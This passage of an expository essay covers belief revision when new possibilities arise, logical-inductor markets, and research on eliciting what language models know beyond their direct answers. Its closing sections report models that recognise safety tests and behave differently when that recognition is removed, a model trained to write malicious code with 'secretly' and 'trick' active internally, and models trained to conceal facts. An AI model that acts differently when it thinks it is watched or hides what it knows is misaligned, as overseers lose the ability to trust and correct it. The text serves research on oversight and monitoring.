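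From assumptions about how a person's choices before and after the discovery should fit together, they prove that the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same. If s and t are old states, and E(s) and E(t) are the sets of new states they split into, then

π(s)/π(t) = π′(E(s))/π′(E(t)),

where π gives the old probabilities and π′ the new ones. If the owner thought it 99 times as likely that the jade would be there as that it would not, she should still think so after learning that there are two minerals.

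Like the original price, the rule doesn't determine how to divide the 99%. Splits of 98 to 1 and 1 to 98 both satisfy it. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's starting probabilities come from either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, propose an extra assumption that narrows down the new probabilities.

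Philosophers have questioned even what the rule does settle. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can fail both for refinement, which splits an existing possibility, and for expansion, which adds one outside all the old ones.

Their example of refinement is a cinema that shows one foreign film a night. You think it is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the film's language may be easy or difficult. The owner of the cinema is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If you give easy language an 80% chance, and think that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 50% to

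0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

The relative probability of two old possibilities has changed, and you don't seem to have been irrational. One could object that you already knew about the owner, so you should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have made that inference before it occurred to you that the language could vary.

A defender of the rule could also split the episode into two steps, first gaining a new concept, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then separately learning something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing seems to prompt the second step.

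The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a simpler counterexample, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss in *Beyond Uncertainty*. You are about to see somebody toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" a probability of 50% each. Then you realise some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 10% and keep the ratio of heads to lion the same, both fall to 45%, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 50% and lion should fall to 40%.

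Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues from such cases that there are two tasks. People must first work out how their possibilities have changed, and only then can they use a rule to extend their beliefs to the new ones. In the coin case, they would first have to notice that "lion" and "tails" are no longer equivalent. Schipper (2025) considers a person who is not quite sure of their starting probabilities and keeps several alternative sets. This person may switch to another set after becoming aware of something new, so the ratios change even though each set on its own follows the rule.

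Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same if the new concept is not evidence for one over the other and nothing else about the discovery affects how the two relate. They point out that this follows from how they define these conditions, so it helps identify cases where old ratios can be kept but adds no further rule of rationality.

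In a market, old prices can also move because a new share lets traders combine what they know. In the election example, adding a share on the Iowa caucus let two traders do this, which moved the price of the election share. Adding a sentence about jadeite could do the same for traders who each know something different about the stone. Suppose the price of "the jade will be in the vault" falls from 99 cents to 70 soon after the new sentence starts trading. The new price may be the first accurate one, but an overseer who insisted on the old ratios would treat the change as a malfunction.

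An owner who learns one new concept will probably encounter others later. *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes how gemologists discovered that the stone that dealers sell as "jadeite" is a rock made up of three minerals. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can reasonably expect to become aware of more possibilities even though they cannot predict which ones. An owner who expects this has some reason to prefer plans that leave the stone alone, since those plans are more likely to preserve whatever later turns out to matter about it.

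## Experiments on knowledge that direct questions miss

Nobody appears to have published a test of a logical inductor at scale. Work since the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues seems almost entirely theoretical, and an algorithm that finds prices by brute force would be far too slow to run a chemical plant. The laboratory markets described earlier used real prices, but their traders were students. So there is no direct evidence about what overseers could learn from prices in a large market of programs.

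The closest evidence comes from other AI systems, mostly language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These systems don't put prices on sentences, so researchers ask them for probabilities, compare those probabilities with the systems' decisions, or examine their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

A stated probability is accurate if it fits what happens in the world, coherent if it obeys the laws of probability together with the system's other answers, and faithful if it matches the internal state that the system acts on. A system's answers can be coherent without being faithful. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a related proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who would attribute a belief to a model based on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use rather than a single statement.

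### What incoherent forecasts cost

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for probabilities on logically related questions. They measured how incoherent the answers were by calculating the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them.

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to "the bill will pass" and 60% to "the bill will not pass". Treat these as the prices of a market maker that pays traders for improving them. A trader who moves a sentence's probability from p to q receives log(q/p) dollars if the sentence is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. By moving the two probabilities to about 45% and 55%, the trader makes about one cent whether or not the bill passes. If the model gives probability a to a sentence and b to its negation, the most a trader can be sure of making is

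−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a sure profit of nearly six cents, because mistakes close to certainty cost more.

Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as inconsistent if the sure profit was at least a cent. They tested ten logical rules on questions from two forecasting platforms and on questions generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The table gives results for four of the rules. In each cell, the first figure is for the platform questions and the second is for the news questions.

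| Rule | How often o1-mini broke it | Correlation between sure profit and Brier score, across models |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its negation add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P, times Q given P, equals "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

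OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, still broke the simplest rule more than half the time. Models that broke the conditional probability rule less badly were clearly better forecasters. The negation rule was a poor guide to forecasting skill, since models that broke it less on the news questions tended to be slightly worse forecasters.

Some of the correlation arises because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. With all ten rules combined, the sure profit correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 and 0.49. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with it at 0.55 and 0.38, so coherence measured this way predicted forecasting performance only slightly better than an unrelated exam did. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of models was small in either case.

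A more informative test is to make a model coherent and measure whether its accuracy changes. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, did the trader's calculation, and returned the corrected probability. Its answers became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The researchers could afford only a few versions of this experiment, but the result isn't surprising, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the first two rules in the table.

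A logical inductor's prices would obey all ten rules in the long run, but overseers could not conclude from this that the prices were accurate. In a real market with few traders, a violation of several cents would still be a useful sign that nobody had worked on those prices.

These models are now old. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites a 2025 study by Freedman and Toni in which models' reported credences still broke basic axioms of probability. But by September 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) had found that contradictions between answers to differently framed questions were much less common in the most capable models.

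### Consistent answers to a different question

If beliefs are coherent, one might be able to find them inside a network by looking for something coherent. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. The training never uses the correct answers. It only makes this quantity as small as possible, summed over all the questions:

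[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 50% every time. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a network besides truth would pass this test.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions passes this test. For example, a probe could track only whether a question has an even number of letters. When the number is even, it gives the "yes" text a probability of 1 and the "no" text a probability of 0, and when the number is odd, it does the reverse. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe doesn't track whether the answers are true.

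The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training would find one, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. One used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, the probes distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them identified the added word perfectly.

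When a sentence about what someone called Alice thought of the review replaced the random words, the probes learned Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms. On questions about companies, where her opinion mattered, nearly half the probes learned to predict it.

In the Alice experiments, a method meant to find what the model knew instead found what Alice thought, which is a small version of the human simulator problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect later consistency-based methods that don't use labelled answers to have the same difficulty separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

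Contrast-consistent search checks a sentence only against its negation, whereas the limiting prices of a logical inductor satisfy every logical relation. That would exclude some impostors, but not the jeweller's scrambled interpretation of "the diamond", which passes every logical check. Developers of a market would face the same problem when they trained a translator from English into formal sentences. If they rewarded the translator only for consistency, it could translate "the review is positive" as "Alice thinks the review is positive" and still receive the full reward.

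### Knowledge behind a false answer

Labelled examples help a great deal in finding knowledge that direct questions miss. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers to questions they could have got right. They trained a separate copy of each of eight small models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt but makes a particular kind of mistake when the name is Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as "21 + 34 = 65".

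The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Because Alice's outputs are correct, a probe that detects the correct answer and a probe that detects what the model is about to output give the same results on the training data. The two probes give different results on Bob's questions.

The researchers measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Probes trained on Bob's answers averaged 53%, and probes trained on Alice's hard questions averaged 87%. The best method recovered 75% of this gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, reaching about 79%. It recovered 89% of the gap when it didn't also have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on the easy questions, but only 15% when trained without labels on all the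 questions together.

They also tried the Alignment Research Center's idea of flagging when a model produces its output in an unusual way. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5.

This is fairly good news for eliciting latent knowledge, because the probes mostly found the correct answer even though they could have found the model's output instead. But these models had learned their facts from ordinary text before light fine-tuning taught them Bob's mistakes. Nothing in the training made a detailed model of human judgement useful, and the researchers knew all the answers. A system trained from the start to predict what people will conclude might be much harder to probe.

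In the vault market, the trader who forecasts the judges resembles a quirky model answering as Bob. If the trader is a neural network, overseers could train a probe on its activations from nights they understand, then apply it on other nights. They would then learn something the price leaves out, although it would be one trader's belief rather than the market's.

Later work has moved towards methods for answering more open questions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact without stating it. For one model, the fact was that the user was a woman. When asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", it refused to answer, but its activations during the refusal showed strong signals for "female". The researchers judged each method by whether a smaller model could guess the secret from what the method found. They told the smaller model something about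 the secret beforehand, which made its task easier than that of an overseer who doesn't know what is hidden.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows. It compares this approach with LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret activations.

Three papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about what such readings mean. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes for truth to models playing characters from earlier periods. A probe for whether people of the period believed a statement was nearly at right angles to the probe for truth, meaning the two directions are almost unrelated. This suggests that a model can represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". That is encouraging for anyone who wants a direct translator, but the paper warns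 that a probe for truth may actually be tracking how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a model chose a secret for a guessing game. At various turns, the experimenters made a copy of the conversation, asked the copy what the secret was, and treated its reply as the belief the model had held before the question. But the copy may have made up its reply when asked. Prices have an advantage because overseers can look up last week's price without asking anyone to remember it.

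*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026) used probes to decode both a model's beliefs and the choices those beliefs implied. The better a probe could decode the choices, the more closely the model behaved like a Bayesian reasoner, but there was no such relationship for decoding the beliefs. The paper concludes that probes alone cannot show whether a decoded belief plays any part in a model's predictions, and then tests this by altering the beliefs directly. A market would need the same test if a separate neural network chose its actions.

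### Do decisions match stated probabilities?

Researchers can check part of this without looking inside a system. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked the models to choose what to do.

They then applied two tests. If the stated probability includes everything the model knows about the patient's condition, its choice of action should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. And as the stated probability rises, the choices should shift towards actions that make more sense for an ill patient. The tests don't require anyone to know how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, and they allow for some randomness in its choices.

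In four medical settings, the models' actions revealed information that their stated probabilities omitted. For the strongest models, the amount was small.

The first test would work well on a market. Suppose the price of "this pump has a worn bearing" is 20 cents for each of 100 pumps, and 20 of them turn out to have worn bearings. The prices look accurate. Suppose also that the system sent inspectors to 20 of the pumps, and 12 of those had worn bearings, compared with 8 of the other 80. The system's choices separated pumps with a 60% chance of wear from pumps with a 10% chance, so they must depend on something that the price leaves out. Overseers could discover this without finding the neural network that made the choices, as long as they eventually learned which bearings were worn.

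Passing the first test proves little by itself. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a system that states random probabilities and acts at random also passes, because its actions contain no information.

Smolin and Wilder asked whether one number could summarise what a model believes about a yes-or-no question. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, multiple-choice answers, decisions, and bets at stated odds. They used some of the outputs to infer a hidden degree of belief z, then used z to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision a, their model is

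log-odds of a = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β describe how readily the model chooses "yes" and how sharply its choice depends on z.

For highly capable models, z predicted the outputs well. Its predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The model's stated probability was also a fairly good measure of z, especially for the most capable models. For weaker models, z predicted much less.

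Direct questions therefore seem to work better on the best current models than the older experiments would suggest. But this is evidence that a model's statements agree with its decisions, and a model would do just as well if both followed what a doctor would conclude. The tasks also gave the models little reason to hide anything. Because people had written every question in advance, the experiment could not reveal a belief in a concept that nobody had asked about.

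Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason for a while, then made several copies of it and questioned each separately. The inferred belief changed noticeably as the reasoning went on. An overseer who asks a language model what it believes may therefore get an answer that holds only for that conversation. A market has one price for each sentence each day, so it is easier to say whose belief the price represents.

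### Chess ideas and new words

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. There was therefore no particular reason for its concepts to match those of human players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero's network that seemed to go beyond what human players know. The researchers showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving positions of that kind.

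Ideally, an alert about a missing concept would lead to this sort of teaching, and the study shows that people can learn at least some concepts that have no human name. But the study was small, its participants were exceptional, and its setting was unusually convenient, because a chess position contains everything relevant to the next move and AlphaZero's results leave little doubt that its ideas are worth learning. The grandmasters' improvement shows that they could find better moves, but they might have done so without learning quite the same concept as AlphaZero, just as a dealer could learn to sort two kinds of jade by feel and have the boundary slightly wrong.

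In a market whose traders are neural networks, overseers could look for concepts in the same way. They would start from what a successful trader computes, a far smaller search than going through every program a formal language can describe. The chess study doesn't show how they would recognise which of these concepts was the one that mattered.

People also need a way to refer to a concept once they have found it. Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for coining new words. They say a new word lets people refer to a machine's concept briefly but doesn't solve the separate problem of not understanding it. A useful word must be broad enough to apply in many situations but narrow enough to be informative. People can then combine it with the words they already have.

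*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tested new words on language models. In one experiment, the researchers put ten examples of a concept in a prompt and told the model that "~foo" was the word for it. They could then request "a ~foo answer". They also used a survey of 12 questions to get models to describe in plain language what a new word meant. The survey is the most relevant part for overseers, since it could turn a label into an explanation. However, at least some of the concepts came from an existing benchmark, so people could already describe them. Teaching a model a word for such a concept is easier than learning from a model a concept that people don't have.

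A market could trade the sentence "this stone is ~foo" and settle it by running the part of a trader's program that tells jadeite from nephrite. The owner could then look up the price of a short sentence instead of reading a page of code. She could also look up the prices of compound sentences, such as "the stone will be ~foo and the medicine will work", to learn why ~foo was worth asking about.

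### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the boundary between what a model can report and what it uses but cannot report. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), compares this boundary to one in people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that keeps them upright.

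Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works on one layer at a time. For each word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, it calculates which change in the activations would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. The lens can then be applied to the activations at some point in a text to give a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to use. Typically about 25 of these are active at once. Together they make up the reportable part of the activations, which never accounts for more than a tenth of the total variation.

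In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the model's representation of various concepts into the reportable part and the rest. The reportable part held only 6% to 7% of the variation. When they swapped one concept's reportable part for another's, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Making a change of the same size by swapping the rest did this in 5% of trials.

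The model also uses the reportable part in silent reasoning. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a probe can give, because changing the internal state changed the answer.

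Other tasks bypassed the reportable part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations as it read the question. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

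An experiment on line lengths shows the boundary most clearly. To continue a text with short, even lines, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could break lines in the right places while no numbers appeared in the reportable part. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in that part did not change the line breaks. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the reportable part and the model answered "46". With the same swap, it answered "65". The pattern held across eleven passages.

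The model therefore already had the information and could report it, but moved it into the reportable part only when a question required it. A logical inductor does nothing similar, because looking up a price does not direct any effort towards the question. If a trader uses a line's length to bet on where the next line will break, the length stays inside the trader until a sentence about it is traded. Asking the model a question is more like adding that sentence to the market than like looking up a price.

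The 93% figure measures variation in a model's activations, not the share of its knowledge that it cannot report. Much of the variation outside the reportable part seems to come from low-level processing, such as handling syntax, and some may come from concepts that the model could describe in several words. The lens shows only single entries in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", the name of a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two unrelated words. Similarly, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. Methods that describe activations in whole sentences don't have these limits, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that such descriptions may be invented.

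Researchers have already used the lens to find things that overseers would want to know. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's output when the model had not said that it recognised a test. When the researchers removed those components, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

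Gurnee and colleagues still do not claim that monitoring the reportable part is enough. A harmful habit that training reinforced often enough might run automatically, like the line breaks, and a plan built around a concept with no single-word name might not show up clearly. A market's overseers would face both problems if they read only the prices of sentences in their own vocabulary.
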